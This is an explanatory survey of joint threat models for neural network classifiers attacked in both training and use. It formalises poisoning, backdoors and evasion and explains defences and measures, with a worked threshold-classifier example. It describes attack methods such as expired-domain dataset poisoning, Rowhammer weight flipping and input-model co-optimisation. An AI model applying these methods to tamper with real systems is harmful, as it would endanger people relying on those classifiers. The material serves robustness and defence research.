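# Joint threat models for neural networks attacked both in training and in use

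## Evasion, poisoning and backdoor attacks, and how each is measured

A neural network classifier sorts inputs, such as photographs, into classes using numerical weights that a training procedure sets from labelled examples. An attacker can corrupt the examples or the weights before anyone uses the classifier, or alter the inputs at inference, when the finished classifier processes them. Researchers have mostly studied training-time and inference-time attacks independently, with separate defences and test scores. A joint threat model states what one attacker, or several cooperating, can change in training and at inference, and within what limits. This is useful because a classifier can pass a test against each attack alone and still fail against someone who combines them.

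### From data collection to live inputs

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), one of the first papers on backdoored networks, uses a traffic-sign classifier as its example. People collect labelled photographs, train a network on them and publish the weights. An operator then loads the weights onto a machine, and a camera supplies pictures to classify. Different people can tamper at each step.

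Outsiders can tamper with large image datasets because these are often distributed as lists of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the pictures afresh. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, pointed out that domain names expire, and that whoever buys an expired domain can choose the pictures later users download from it, though not the captions, which are fixed in the list. They calculated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, a widely used set of captioned images, and that $1,000 would have bought control of at least 0.02% to 0.79% of the images in each of the ten datasets they studied. These estimates predate the integrity checks that six of the ten datasets then adopted, which compare each downloaded file with a fingerprint of the original.

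Training itself is open to attack when a customer outsources it. Gu and colleagues describe a customer who specifies the architecture, receives weights from a contractor, and accepts them if accuracy on a private validation set meets a threshold. The contractor can change the data, the labels or the training settings, or write the weights by hand. Maintainers of the software libraries have some of the same power. The US standards institute NIST (2025) lists control of source code as a separate capability in its taxonomy of attacks, alongside control of training data, the model and test data.

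After release, a backdoored model puts the people who download it at risk. Many developers save money by retraining a published network for a new task, but retraining does not reliably remove a backdoor. Gu and colleagues planted a backdoor in a classifier of US traffic signs, then retrained it on Swedish ones. When the attacker's pattern appeared on Swedish signs, the retrained network's accuracy still fell by 25% on average.

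An attacker can tamper with even a clean model while it is in memory. Roy, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ROBBIN*, considered an ordinary cloud customer whose programs share a physical machine with the classifier. By repeatedly activating some rows of memory, that customer can flip bits in neighbouring rows, an effect known as Rowhammer, and so change the model's weights. On small image classifiers and three commercial memory chips, the resulting backdoor worked on close to 90% of the images that carried its pattern, while accuracy on normal images stayed above 83%. The attacker needs a copy of the model and a map of the chip's weak cells.

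Attacks on live inputs require the least privilege, since an attacker may need only a sticker and a stop sign. NIST reports that the face recognition service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its identity checks in the second half of 2020, by people using masks, deepfakes or pictures of somebody else. In another case NIST describes, researchers examined 4,600 samples that had left a commercial phishing detector uncertain and found 100 adversarial examples, which attackers had made by cropping, masking and blurring images. None of the attackers in either case seems to have used the optimisation methods common in the research literature, so the formulas below describe a more capable opponent.

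Nothing stops one person from holding several of these positions. The owner of an expired domain can also print a sticker.

### Evasion

In an evasion attack the attacker leaves the trained model alone and changes an input. Let $\theta$ be the weights, $x$ an image, $y$ its correct label, and $L$ the loss, a number that grows as the model's output moves away from the correct label. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write the attacker's problem as a maximisation over the perturbation $\delta$:

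$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)$$

The attacker's budget, $\varepsilon$, limits the size of the change $\delta$. The $\ell_\infty$ norm measures the largest change to any single pixel value, so with $\varepsilon = 8$ on the usual 0-to-255 scale, the attacker may change every pixel by up to 8. The other common choice, the $\ell_2$ norm, measures the overall length of the change. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) notes that an $\ell_2$ budget of 1.0 allows a change of 255 to one pixel, or of 8 to each of a thousand pixels. Keeping either norm small is a rough stand-in for requiring that a person would still see the same thing. If the model misclassifies $x+\delta$, then $x+\delta$ is an adversarial example.

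Exact solutions are impractical for large networks, so attackers search, usually with projected gradient descent (PGD). The search starts at a random point within the limit. At each step the attacker computes how the loss would respond to a small change in each pixel, moves every pixel a distance $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss, and pulls the result back inside the limit if it has strayed out:

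$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big)$$

Here $\Pi$ is the pulling back, or projection. The attacker then restarts from other random points and keeps the result that is worst for the model. Mądry and colleagues ran 100,000 restarts on each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, which suggests that other gradient-based attacks would seldom do much better. This doesn't prove it, and a model that withstands PGD may still have adversarial examples that the search missed.

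PGD requires access to the model's weights. An attacker without them can estimate the gradients by querying the model, or run PGD on a substitute model, since the result often also works on the target model.

### Poisoning

An evasion attacker takes $\theta$ as given. In a poisoning attack $\theta$ is the thing that the attacker influences, and this makes the mathematics harder, because a training run stands between the attacker's choice and its effect. Huang, Geiping and colleagues (2020), in *MetaPoison*, set it out in two levels:

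$$\min_{X_p} L_{\mathrm{adv}}\big(x_t, y_{\mathrm{adv}};\, \theta^*(X_p)\big) \quad \text{where} \quad \theta^*(X_p) = \arg\min_\theta L_{\mathrm{train}}(X_c \cup X_p, Y;\, \theta)$$

The victim unknowingly trains on a mix of clean images $X_c$ and the attacker's images $X_p$, which produces weights $\theta^*$. The attacker chooses $X_p$ so that the trained model assigns the wrong label $y_{\mathrm{adv}}$ to one chosen image $x_t$, which is itself left unaltered. For example, the model might label a picture of a parrot "dog".

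To score each candidate $X_p$ exactly, the attacker would have to train a network fully. Huang and colleagues instead look only two training steps ahead, average over 24 networks at different stages of training, and adjust the poison images 60 times. Making 500 poison images for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, took about six hours on one graphics processor. The images keep their correct labels (a clean-label attack). PGD, applied here to training images, keeps them within 8 brightness levels of the originals, apart from a slight shift of colour.

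Other poisoning attacks aim to lower the model's overall accuracy. Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022) note in *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, a survey of more than 100 papers, that a dishonest contractor could hardly get away with this, because the customer would notice the lost accuracy when validating the model. Validation is less effective against an attack that targets a single picture, and less effective still against a backdoor.

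### Backdoors

A backdoored model behaves normally until a particular pattern, the trigger, appears in the input. Gu and colleagues set the attacker two conditions. The model's accuracy on the customer's validation set must reach the agreed threshold, and its output must differ from an honestly trained model's on every input with the trigger. Both conditions are easy to meet at once. In *STRIP*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019) stamped a small square on 600 of 50,000 training images of handwritten digits and relabelled all 600 as "7". Their network classified 98.86% of clean digits correctly, about as many as an honestly trained one, and classified 99.86% of digits with the square as "7".

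The trigger need not be a square. Cinà and colleagues also describe faint patterns blended across the whole image, and natural-looking changes such as a pair of sunglasses on a face. They write the backdoor attacker's problem in the same two-level form as other poisoning, with a different goal:

$$\min_{X_p} L\big(V;\, \theta^*(X_p)\big) + L\big(V^{t};\, \theta^*(X_p)\big)$$

$V$ is a set of clean validation images, and $V^t$ contains images with the trigger $t$ added and the attacker's label attached. A low first term means the model is accurate on clean images, and a low second term means it tends to assign the attacker's label to images with the trigger.

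A backdoor attacker already needs access at both stages, first to corrupt the model before use and then to present it with the trigger. NIST calls backdoors the only attacks in the literature that need control of both training and testing data, though it adds that an attacker can also plant one by controlling the source code. The Rowhammer attack shows that altering the weights in memory works too. Even so, backdoor research has mostly not covered the joint attacker, because the usual backdoor attack is so limited at inference time. The attacker chooses the trigger in advance and, as Cinà and colleagues observe, what appears at test time normally has to match it exactly, so the attacker does not search over the input.

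Backdoors also differ from adversarial examples in origin. Gu and colleagues treat adversarial examples as bugs in honestly trained models and backdoors as something an attacker puts in. Universal perturbations blur this distinction. These are single patterns that cause errors on most images, even in honestly trained networks, and to an outside observer they look much like triggers.

### Four defences

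**Adversarial training** is the main practical defence against evasion. The trainer attacks the current model at each step, usually with PGD, and trains on the resulting adversarial examples with their correct labels. In the notation of Mądry and colleagues:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

Their 2017 network for CIFAR-10 kept 46% accuracy under their strongest attacks. The formula requires the examples to come from $D$, the true distribution of images and labels. If somebody has poisoned the training set, the trainer is making the model robust around the wrong data.

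**Randomised smoothing** replaces a search for attacks with a proof. Given any classifier, the defender adds random Gaussian noise to the input many times and returns the class that comes up most often. If the top class has probability at least $p_A$ under noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, and every other class at most $p_B$, then Cohen and colleagues prove that no perturbation with an $\ell_2$ norm below

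$$R = \tfrac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$$

can change the answer, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With $\sigma = 0.5$, $p_A = 0.9$ and $p_B = 0.1$, the radius is about 0.64. In practice the defender estimates the probabilities by sampling, so the certificate holds with high probability and not with certainty. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in a thousand classes, they certified 49% of test images as correct at radius 0.5 and 12% at radius 3.0. The theorem holds for every classifier, including a poisoned one. But it only guarantees that the answer stays the same, and on a poisoned model the answer that stays the same may be the attacker's.

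**Neural Cleanse** (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) tests a finished model for backdoors. It is based on the idea that a trigger is a small change that moves an image of any class into the target class. For each class, the test searches for the smallest patch that makes the model choose that class when pasted onto images of the other classes. A class is suspected of being a backdoor's target if its patch is abnormally small compared with the others. The score is the distance of the patch size from the median, divided by the median absolute deviation. *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022) gives 1.4826 as the normalising constant. Under the usual rule, used in *Quantization Backdoors to Deep Learning Commercial Frameworks* (2021), a score above 2 indicates a backdoor with 95% confidence.

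That confidence seems too high. *Pick your Poison* (2023) describes Neural Cleanse reconstructing a nearly perfect "trigger" for a class that nobody had poisoned, because the search had found a universal perturbation. On CIFAR-10, the reconstructed trigger for "airplane" looked like an airplane. Neural Cleanse can also miss real backdoors. *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, by Wang, Mei and colleagues, argues that a search for a fixed patch will not find a trigger that consists of a change in the image's style. Researchers still run Neural Cleanse as a standard check, most recently in *Poison-then-Hide* (2026), on backdoors in pretrained vision models.

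**STRIP** checks inputs while the model is running. It blends each incoming image with several others in turn and measures how much the predictions vary. A clean 8 blended with a 5, a 3 and a 0 gets varied predictions, while an 8 with the trigger is classified as a 7 every time. STRIP rejects inputs whose predictions have low entropy, meaning they vary little. When Gao and colleagues set the filter to reject 1% of clean inputs, it let through fewer than 1% of triggered ones overall. They designed it for triggers that work on any image, and it depends on the trigger being strong enough to survive the blending.

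### What the measures hold fixed

| Measure | What the tester counts | What the tester holds fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | Unaltered test images that the model gets right | Everything; there is no attack |
| Robust accuracy | Test images that the model still gets right under a stated evasion attack | The weights, from honest training |
| Certified accuracy | Test images that the model gets right and that carry a proof for a stated budget | The weights, from honest training |
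| Attack success rate (backdoor) | Triggered images that the model puts in the attacker's class | The trigger, with no further perturbation |
| Attack success rate (one target image) | Poisoning attempts after which the model gives that image the attacker's label | The target image, unaltered |

For a given model and attack budget, accuracy under the strongest possible attack lies between certified accuracy and robust accuracy. Robust accuracy is the upper bound because a better attack can only lower it. Images without a certificate may still be safe, so certified accuracy is the lower bound.

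Attack success rate can refer to two different fractions. For a backdoor, it is usually the fraction of inputs to a single model on which the attack works. Huang and colleagues instead divide the number of successful attacks by the number attempted, where each attempt involves training a victim model. A backdoor's success rate also means little without clean accuracy, which Roy and colleagues report alongside it, because a model that assigned every input to the attacker's target class would score 100%.

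Neither robust accuracy nor backdoor success rate covers a search over $\delta$ on poisoned weights. Testers measure robust accuracy by searching over $\delta$ on honestly trained weights. They measure backdoor success rate on poisoned weights, but try only one change to the input, the trigger exactly as planted. Suppose a team measures 46% robust accuracy on a model trained from clean data, and a 2% attack success rate on a poisoned copy after applying some defence. Even if both numbers are right, they don't limit how often the poisoned copy will fail when the attacker adds the trigger and then runs PGD on the rest of the image.

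## How a joint threat model is written down

A tester who wants to find out how often a poisoned model fails when the attacker also searches over its inputs must first write down what that attacker may do. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, treats corrupted training data and altered inputs as two threat models. A joint threat model contains everything in both, plus some details that only matter when an attacker combines the two kinds of attack.

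### What the tester has to specify

The attacker's access usually differs between training and use. *FRAME* (2025), a framework for assessing the risk of such attacks, has separate columns for the powers an attacker needs at each stage. It also covers how often the owner retrains the model and whether the attacker sees the model's outputs once it is in use.

It also helps to state what the attacker can't change. *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the attacker can change the data but not the order of the examples, the starting weights or settings such as the learning rate. This is reasonable for an outsider who buys an expired domain, but wrong for the dishonest contractor of the previous section, who controls all three.

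The attacker's knowledge can also differ between the stages. *Poisoning × Evasion* (Erdogan, Geisler and Günnemann, 2023) studies networks that classify the nodes of a graph, such as papers linked by citations. The attacker sees the whole graph at both stages and knows the model's architecture, but can only query the finished model. Researchers who want guarantees assume the attacker knows much more. In *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, 2026), the attacker knows the training data, the architecture and the value of every weight at every training step. Hardly any attacker knows this much, but a guarantee against one who does also holds against any attacker with the same powers and less knowledge.

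A joint threat model should also specify whether the attacker knows the test inputs while poisoning. A company that wants a recommendation engine to favour its product knows which product that is, but somebody poisoning a traffic-sign classifier doesn't know exactly which pictures a car will take. *Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2022) calls an attack instance-targeted if the attacker knows the test inputs, and contrasts such attacks with those in older work, where the attacker only tries to raise the overall error rate.

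The attacker's goal can be narrower than causing any error. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (Sosnin, Müller and colleagues, 2024) defines a set of safe outputs for each input, and the attacker succeeds only if the model's output falls outside that set. In the paper's example, a model can safely mistake a lane marking for a person, but not a person for a lane marking.

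Their poisoning budget lets the attacker alter at most $n$ examples, moving each input by at most $\epsilon$ and each label by at most $\nu$. Setting $\nu = 0$ gives clean-label poisoning, and setting $\epsilon = 0$ gives an attacker who can only flip labels. They also consider an attacker who may add or remove up to $n$ examples of any kind.

The order of moves is usually poison, train, evade, so the attacker sees the trained model, or at least its outputs, before choosing the inputs. Training normally involves random choices that the attacker can't predict, so a backdoor trigger fixed in advance has to work however training turns out. An attacker who moves last can instead fit the perturbation to the trained model.

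Finally, there may be several attackers. Pang, Ji and colleagues point out in *A Tale of Evil Twins* (2019) that adversaries may collude. A threat model can treat attackers who share a goal and coordinate fully as one attacker with their combined access. If the attackers are independent, it needs to list a goal for each, and their attacks may interfere with each other.

The table compares four published joint models. Two come from work on defences. *Certified Robust Neural Networks* (Bennouna, Lucas and Van Parys, 2023) proposes a training method for both kinds of corruption, and *FullCert* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2024) computes certificates.

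| Source | Change in training | Change at inference | Budgets | Attacker's goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pang and colleagues | The model, through its data or its weights | Chosen target inputs, within a set distance | Separate | A chosen class for each target |
| Erdogan and colleagues | Edges of the graph | More edges of the graph, after training | Shared | Low accuracy over the test nodes |
| Bennouna and colleagues | Up to a fraction $\alpha$ of the examples, in any way | Every test input, within a set of allowed noise | Separate | High average loss on test data |
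| Lorenz and colleagues | Every training input, by at most $\epsilon$ per value | The test input, by at most $\epsilon'$ per value | Separate | A wrong label on a given input |

### The joint risk

Let $S$ be the clean training set, and let $\mathcal{T}(S)$ be all the training sets the attacker could turn it into. Training on one of them, $S'$, produces weights $\theta(S')$, and $f_{\theta(S')}(x)$ is the label that the resulting model gives to input $x$. For each of $k$ test inputs $x_i$ with correct label $y_i$, let $B(x_i)$ be all the versions of that input that the attacker could submit. The joint risk is

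$$R_{\text{joint}} = \max_{S' \in \mathcal{T}(S)} \; \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \; \max_{x' \in B(x_i)} \mathbf{1}\big[f_{\theta(S')}(x') \neq y_i\big]$$

The attacker picks a training set, the victim trains on it, and the attacker then picks the worst allowed version of each test input. The term $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the model is wrong and 0 when it is right, so $R_{\text{joint}}$ is the share of test inputs that the model gets wrong. Accuracy under the joint attack is $1 - R_{\text{joint}}$. If training is random, the tester averages this share over training runs before taking the outer maximum.

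The 2024 paper by Sosnin and colleagues uses almost this expression and calls it a backdoor attack, but the expression covers more than that name suggests. Their set of allowed inputs can be a whole $\ell_\infty$ ball, which covers an attacker who searches for a new perturbation for every input. An ordinary backdoor attacker needs a single change that works on all the inputs, and adding that requirement moves the inner maximum outside the sum.

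Other versions change what the outer maximum ranges over. Pang and colleagues let the attacker choose the weights directly, as long as the resulting model's predictions on other inputs differ from the clean model's by at most $\delta$ on average. This suits a contractor who can make any change to the model that the customer won't notice.

A defender may also never have seen the clean set $S$. Bennouna and colleagues start from the data the developer has, and assume that somebody may already have corrupted up to a fraction $\alpha$ of it. They ask how badly a model trained on this data could do on noisy test inputs. They add that developers typically don't know which kind of corruption they face, if any.

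The single-stage risks are special cases of the formula. If the attacker can't alter inputs, $B(x_i)$ contains only $x_i$, and the result is the risk under poisoning alone. If the attacker can't alter the data, $\mathcal{T}(S)$ contains only $S$, and the result is the risk under evasion alone. Therefore

$$R_{\text{joint}} \ge \max\big(R_{\text{poison}},\, R_{\text{evade}}\big)$$

An attacker with both kinds of access can always do at least as well as an attacker with only one, because they can still leave the training data alone and carry out the best evasion attack, or poison the data and submit the test inputs unaltered.

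The inequality holds only if doing nothing is an allowed move at each stage, the joint attacker has at least the budget that each single-stage attacker had, and the training procedure and test set stay the same throughout. It applies to the best possible attacks, but testers only have the attacks that their searches find. If a joint search produces fewer failures than evasion alone did, the joint search was too weak, and the tester should report the evasion figure.

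### A classifier with one threshold

The inequality does not determine how much larger the joint risk is. Even in a very small classifier, the joint risk can exceed the sum of the other two risks.

Suppose the inputs are single numbers and the training set has 90 examples of each class, with mean 0 for class 0 and mean 1 for class 1. Training places a threshold midway between the means, at 0.5, and the classifier assigns every input above it to class 1.

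The attacker adds ten examples with value 4, labelled class 0. The mean of class 0 rises to $(90 \times 0 + 10 \times 4)/100 = 0.4$, and the threshold moves to $(0.4 + 1)/2 = 0.7$. At inference the attacker may move each input by up to 0.2, and so moves class-1 inputs down. With five class-1 test points, the results are:

| Test point | No attack | Poisoning alone | Evasion alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
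| 0.6 | right | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| 0.8 | right | right | right | wrong |
| 0.85 | right | right | right | wrong |
| 1.0 | right | right | right | right |
| 1.1 | right | right | right | right |
| Accuracy | 100% | 80% | 80% | 40% |

The classifier gets this point right when it is above the threshold, which is 0.5 without poisoning. Poisoning raises the threshold to 0.7, and evasion moves the point from 0.8 to 0.6. The point stays above the threshold under either attack alone, but falls below it under both, so the classifier gets it wrong.

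A tester who added the two separate failure rates as a cautious estimate would predict at most two failures in five, but there are three. Both attacks break the point at 0.6, so the sum counts it twice, and the separate tests identify only one vulnerable point.

A point's margin $m$ is its distance above the original threshold. If poisoning uses up $a$ of that margin and evasion uses up $b$, poisoning alone breaks the points with $m < a$, evasion alone breaks those with $m < b$, and the joint attack breaks those with $m < a + b$. The joint attack therefore also breaks points whose margins are at least as large as both $a$ and $b$ but smaller than their sum. Here $a = b = 0.2$, so the points at 0.8 and 0.85, with margins of 0.3 and 0.35, fail only under the joint attack.

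No gap appears if no test points fall in that band. The joint attack causes no errors if every margin exceeds the combined shift of 0.4. If every margin is below 0.2, either attack alone makes the model misclassify every point. If the test points were 0.6, 0.95, 1.0, 1.05 and 1.1, accuracy would be 80% in all three attacked cases, because the model would misclassify the point at 0.6 under either attack alone and classify the other four correctly even under the joint attack.

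The direction of the poisoning matters too, because independent attackers can cancel each other out. If an unrelated attacker adds ten examples at −3, labelled class 1, the mean of class 1 drops to 0.6 and the threshold to 0.3. Someone who then tries evasion on the five class-1 points can't get any of them misclassified, not even the one at 0.6.

In real networks, poisoning can change each input's margin by a different amount, and it can also change how far a given perturbation moves the model's output, so in general the two effects don't add. The size of the gap has to be measured by attacking real models.

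### Separate and shared budgets

The attacker in the example has a budget of ten training examples and a separate budget of 0.2 for the shift, and using one does not reduce the other. Separate budgets are the natural choice when the stages have different units, because nobody can say how many poisoned photographs are equivalent to one brightness level. They also make the single-stage tests easy to recover, since setting either budget to zero removes that attack.

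But the joint attacker then has more resources in total than either single-stage attacker. Part of the drop from 80% to 40% may come from these extra resources rather than from combining the attacks. To check, suppose both stages share a budget of ten units, and each unit allows either one poisoned example or 0.02 of movement at inference. Using all ten units at one stage gives a shift of 0.2, as before. The best mixture is five units at each stage. The five poisoned examples move the threshold by $10/95 \approx 0.105$, and the other five units move the input by 0.1, for a total of about 0.205. Only the point at 0.6 is misclassified, so accuracy stays at 80%, the same as under a single-stage attack.

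Both calculations are correct. Separate budgets suit a developer who wants to know what someone with a certain level of access could do, since the limits on data tampering and on visible changes to an image usually have independent causes. A shared budget is useful for judging whether combining attacks at both stages is an efficient use of effort.

Sharing one budget between training and use makes sense for graphs, because the attacker adds and removes edges at both stages. Erdogan and colleagues allow changes amounting to 5% of the edges in total, half at each stage. On Cora, a network of 2,708 papers, this split lowered the accuracy of one common type of graph neural network to 35%, compared with 41% when the whole budget went to evasion and 46% when it all went to poisoning.

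Against another type of network (GAT) on the same data, evasion with the whole budget left 22% accuracy, while the split attack left 29%. This doesn't contradict the inequality, because the experiment fixed the split at half and half, whereas an attacker free to choose it could have put the whole budget into evasion. A threat model with a shared budget should therefore specify who chooses the split.

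The size of the training budget can decide whether there is a gap. *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023) notes that most poisoning papers alter 10–30% of the training data, which contrasts with what practitioners reported in the survey it draws on. In the threshold classifier, ten added examples make up about 5% of the training set. One added example makes up about 0.6%, which is within the range that Carlini and colleagues estimated an attacker could have controlled by buying $1,000 of expired domains. Adding one example moves the threshold by only 0.02, and the joint attack then breaks nothing that evasion alone would not.

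That might be too reassuring, since the mean of 90 numbers is hard to shift with a single example. The 2026 paper by Sosnin and colleagues cites attacks on less than 1% of the training data that severely compromised a model's predictions.

### One poisoned dataset, or a different one for each input

In the formula, the maximum over training sets stands outside the sum. The attacker must choose one poisoned dataset, and it has to serve for every test input. The maximum over inputs stands inside, because the attacker can perturb each image separately. (In the graph attacks even the evasion step is shared, since a single altered graph contains all the test nodes.)

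Many published numbers put both maxima inside:

$$\max_{S'} \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} r_i(S') \;\le\; \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \max_{S'} r_i(S')$$

Here $r_i(S')$ is 1 if some allowed version of input $i$ fools the model trained on $S'$, and 0 otherwise. The right-hand side lets the attacker poison the data separately for each test input.

The threshold classifier shows that accuracy under a joint attack can be much higher than accuracy measured one point at a time. The test set now also includes five class-0 points, at 0.4, 0.2, 0.15, 0 and −0.1, which mirror the class-1 points. The attacker can add any ten training examples with values between −3 and 4. Raising the threshold as far as possible, to 0.7, lets the attacker break three class-1 points with evasion but makes every class-0 point safer. The attacker can instead lower it as far as 0.3, which breaks three class-0 points and makes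 the class-1 points safer. No choice of ten examples breaks more than three of the ten test points, so accuracy under the joint attack is 70%. A tester who checks each point separately will find that six can be broken and will report 40%.

Lorenz and colleagues take the worst case for each input in this way, which makes it much easier to compute. A guarantee based on this worst case is safe because it can only overstate the damage.

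Chen, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning*, measured the overstatement for poisoning alone. They divided the training data among 20 classifiers that vote on each prediction, and counted how many of 10,000 predictions an attacker could change by inserting or deleting one training example. On bank marketing records, the count was 401 when they considered each prediction separately, and 282 when a single poisoned dataset had to cause all the changes. On electricity price data, the counts were 142 and 85.

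With a budget of five examples instead of one, the two counts for the bank data were 5,314 and 5,070, a difference of under 5%. Chen and colleagues explain that a larger budget gives the attacker many more combinations to choose from, and one of them is likely to break most of the vulnerable predictions at once. Per-input counting is therefore least accurate when the budget is small, which is also the more realistic case.

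Papers differ on whether the two counts describe different attackers. In *Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models*, Lai, Xue and colleagues (2025) regard the threat model as the same for both, and the per-input count as a looser calculation, because the attacker actually has one budget for the whole test set. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) likewise defines its collective guarantee as the smallest share of test points that stay correct under one global budget. Balcan and colleagues, by contrast, explicitly allow the attacker to change the corruption from one test example to the next.

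The choice seems to depend on who is asking. An operator who wants to know how many errors to expect across a fleet of cars should use one dataset, since all the cars run the same model. A loan applicant who wants to know whether someone could have poisoned the data to get their application refused should use the per-input answer, because the attacker may have used the whole budget on that one case. For a single input, the two formulas are identical. The success rates that Huang and colleagues reported for single target images are per-input figures, since each target gets its own poison.

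A model that its owner retrains every week on fresh data falls in between. The attacker can poison a new dataset each week, but not a new one for every input.

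## Attacks that optimise training and inference together

An attacker with access to both training and inference can gain from combining poisoning and evasion even without coordinating them, because both may reduce an input's margin, as they did in the threshold classifier. Choosing the poison with the later perturbation in mind could do more damage.

Few researchers have measured either gain on real networks. *SoK* (Duddu, He and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attackers who collude across the machine-learning pipeline, lists 28 papers in which poisoning helps a later attack. In most of them, the later attack extracts private information about the training data, or the poison makes the model treat groups of people less equally. Only three concern evasion. The survey omits at least the graph attacks of Erdogan and colleagues, so the true count is a little higher.

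### One objective for the image and the model

Pang and colleagues call their attack input-model co-optimisation. The attacker starts with a clean model, whose weights are $\theta_0$, and an image $x_0$ that the model should assign to some class $t$ of the attacker's choosing. The attacker may change both the image and the weights, and looks for the pair that solves

$$\min_{x,\,\theta}\; L(\theta, x, t) \;+\; \lambda\,\|x - x_0\| \;+\; \nu\, S(\theta)$$

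The first term measures the attack's success as the loss relative to the attacker's class, so a low value means that the model confidently gives the wrong answer. The second term is the size of the change to the image. In the third, $S(\theta)$ stands for side effects, which Pang and colleagues measure as the share of other inputs on which the altered model disagrees with the clean one. The constants $\lambda$ and $\nu$ set how much the attacker cares about keeping the image change and the side effects small. A person looking at the picture might notice a large change, and a customer validating the model might notice large side effects.

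The version in the previous section has fixed limits on both changes in place of the two penalties.

An attacker can't leave both the model and the image unchanged, because an unaltered model will normally classify an unaltered image correctly. The objective describes evasion when the weights are frozen and poisoning when the image is frozen. If the attacker must add the same change to every target image and make the model assign them all to one class, the result is a backdoor, and the shared change is its trigger.

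The best image and the best weights depend on each other, so the attack alternates between them. First the attacker holds the model fixed and improves the image with PGD, this time moving towards class $t$. Then the attacker holds the image fixed and retrains the model on the original training data mixed with copies of the altered image, labelled $t$. The number of copies is half the batch size, which is the number of examples the model processes in one training step. The attacker repeats the two steps until neither the image nor the weights change much, which usually takes fewer than 20 rounds.

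Pang and colleagues justify alternating between the image and the weights with Danskin's theorem, a result about nested optimisation. If the current image is the best one for the current weights, small adjustments to the weights that suit that image also improve the joint objective. PGD finds only an approximately best image, so for real networks the procedure is a reasonable heuristic that is not guaranteed to find the best joint attack.

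To fill a large part of the training mix with copies of one image, an attacker needs more control over training than they would get by buying a few expired domains. A dishonest contractor has that control, and so does anyone who publishes a pretrained model for others to download. Pang and colleagues have the model publisher in mind.

### Leverage and amplification

The experiments use CIFAR-10, a 20-class subset of ImageNet, skin-lesion photographs in seven diagnostic classes, and traffic signs in 43 classes. The models are ResNets, a standard family of image networks, with clean accuracy from 88% on skin images to 99% on traffic signs. Pang and colleagues randomly picked 1,000 test images as targets, assigned each a random wrong class, and used the other test images to measure side effects. Their algorithm, as stated, handles one target at a time, so the results seem to come from a separately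 poisoned model for each target.

Image change and side effects are both measured on relative scales. An image change of 1 is the amount evasion needs when used alone, and side effects of 1 are the amount poisoning causes when used alone.

On skin images, evasion alone produced an average confidence of about 0.25 in the attacker's target class when the image change was held at 0.2. Poisoning alone reached about 0.4 with its side effects held at 0.2. The joint attack, under both limits, reached more than 0.8. On all four datasets, the joint attack could push confidence to 1, while neither attack alone exceeded 0.9 even at full strength. Pang and colleagues call this the amplification effect.

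The comparison uses separate budgets for the two attacks, so the joint attacker has a larger total budget. It also omits an obvious baseline, an attacker who poisons the model and then runs PGD on the result without planning the two together. Pang and colleagues write that their method does better than simply combining the attacks, but the figures they give in support are for each attack alone, so it is hard to know how much of the rise from 0.4 to 0.8 comes from joint planning and how much from attacking at both stages.

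Their other finding, the leverage effect, is that an attacker can trade image change against side effects, in either direction, while keeping the same level of success. On traffic signs, at a required confidence of 0.9, allowing 5% of the full image change cut the side effects by about 48%. On CIFAR-10, accepting 10% of the full side effects let the attacker shrink the image change by 37%.

These relative reductions are large, but the accuracy loss being reduced is often small. Poisoning alone lowered accuracy on other traffic signs by only 0.27%, so halving that loss recovers about 0.13 of a percentage point, which few customers would notice. On the ImageNet subset, poisoning alone lowered accuracy by 3.83%, and reducing that loss could determine whether a model passes validation.

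Average success rates over random targets may also be a poor guide to what a determined attacker can do. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows that some test examples are much easier to poison than others, and that information from a clean model is enough to predict which. An attacker who can pick the target would do better than the average suggests, while one who needs a particular image, such as a specific patient's scan, may do much worse.

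### Why a small image change can save so much

Pang and colleagues explain the leverage effect with a geometric model. Suppose the boundary between two classes is flat near the target image, which lies at distance $h$ from it. An attacker using only evasion has to move the image across the boundary, while one using only poisoning leaves the image in place and makes the boundary bulge until the bulge contains the image.

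They model the bulge as a cap cut from a sphere, with the smallest radius $r$ that the network can produce. Every input inside the cap changes class. If inputs are spread evenly through such a small region, the side effects are proportional to the cap's volume.

In a joint attack the image moves a fraction $z$ of the way to the boundary, and the cap only needs a height of $(1-z)h$. A low cap of height $c$ has a base of radius about $\sqrt{2rc}$. In $d$ dimensions the base itself has $d-1$ dimensions, so its size grows as $c^{(d-1)/2}$. Multiplying by the height gives a volume proportional to $c^{(d+1)/2}$, and therefore

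$$\frac{S_{\text{joint}}}{S_{\text{poison}}} \approx (1-z)^{(d+1)/2}$$

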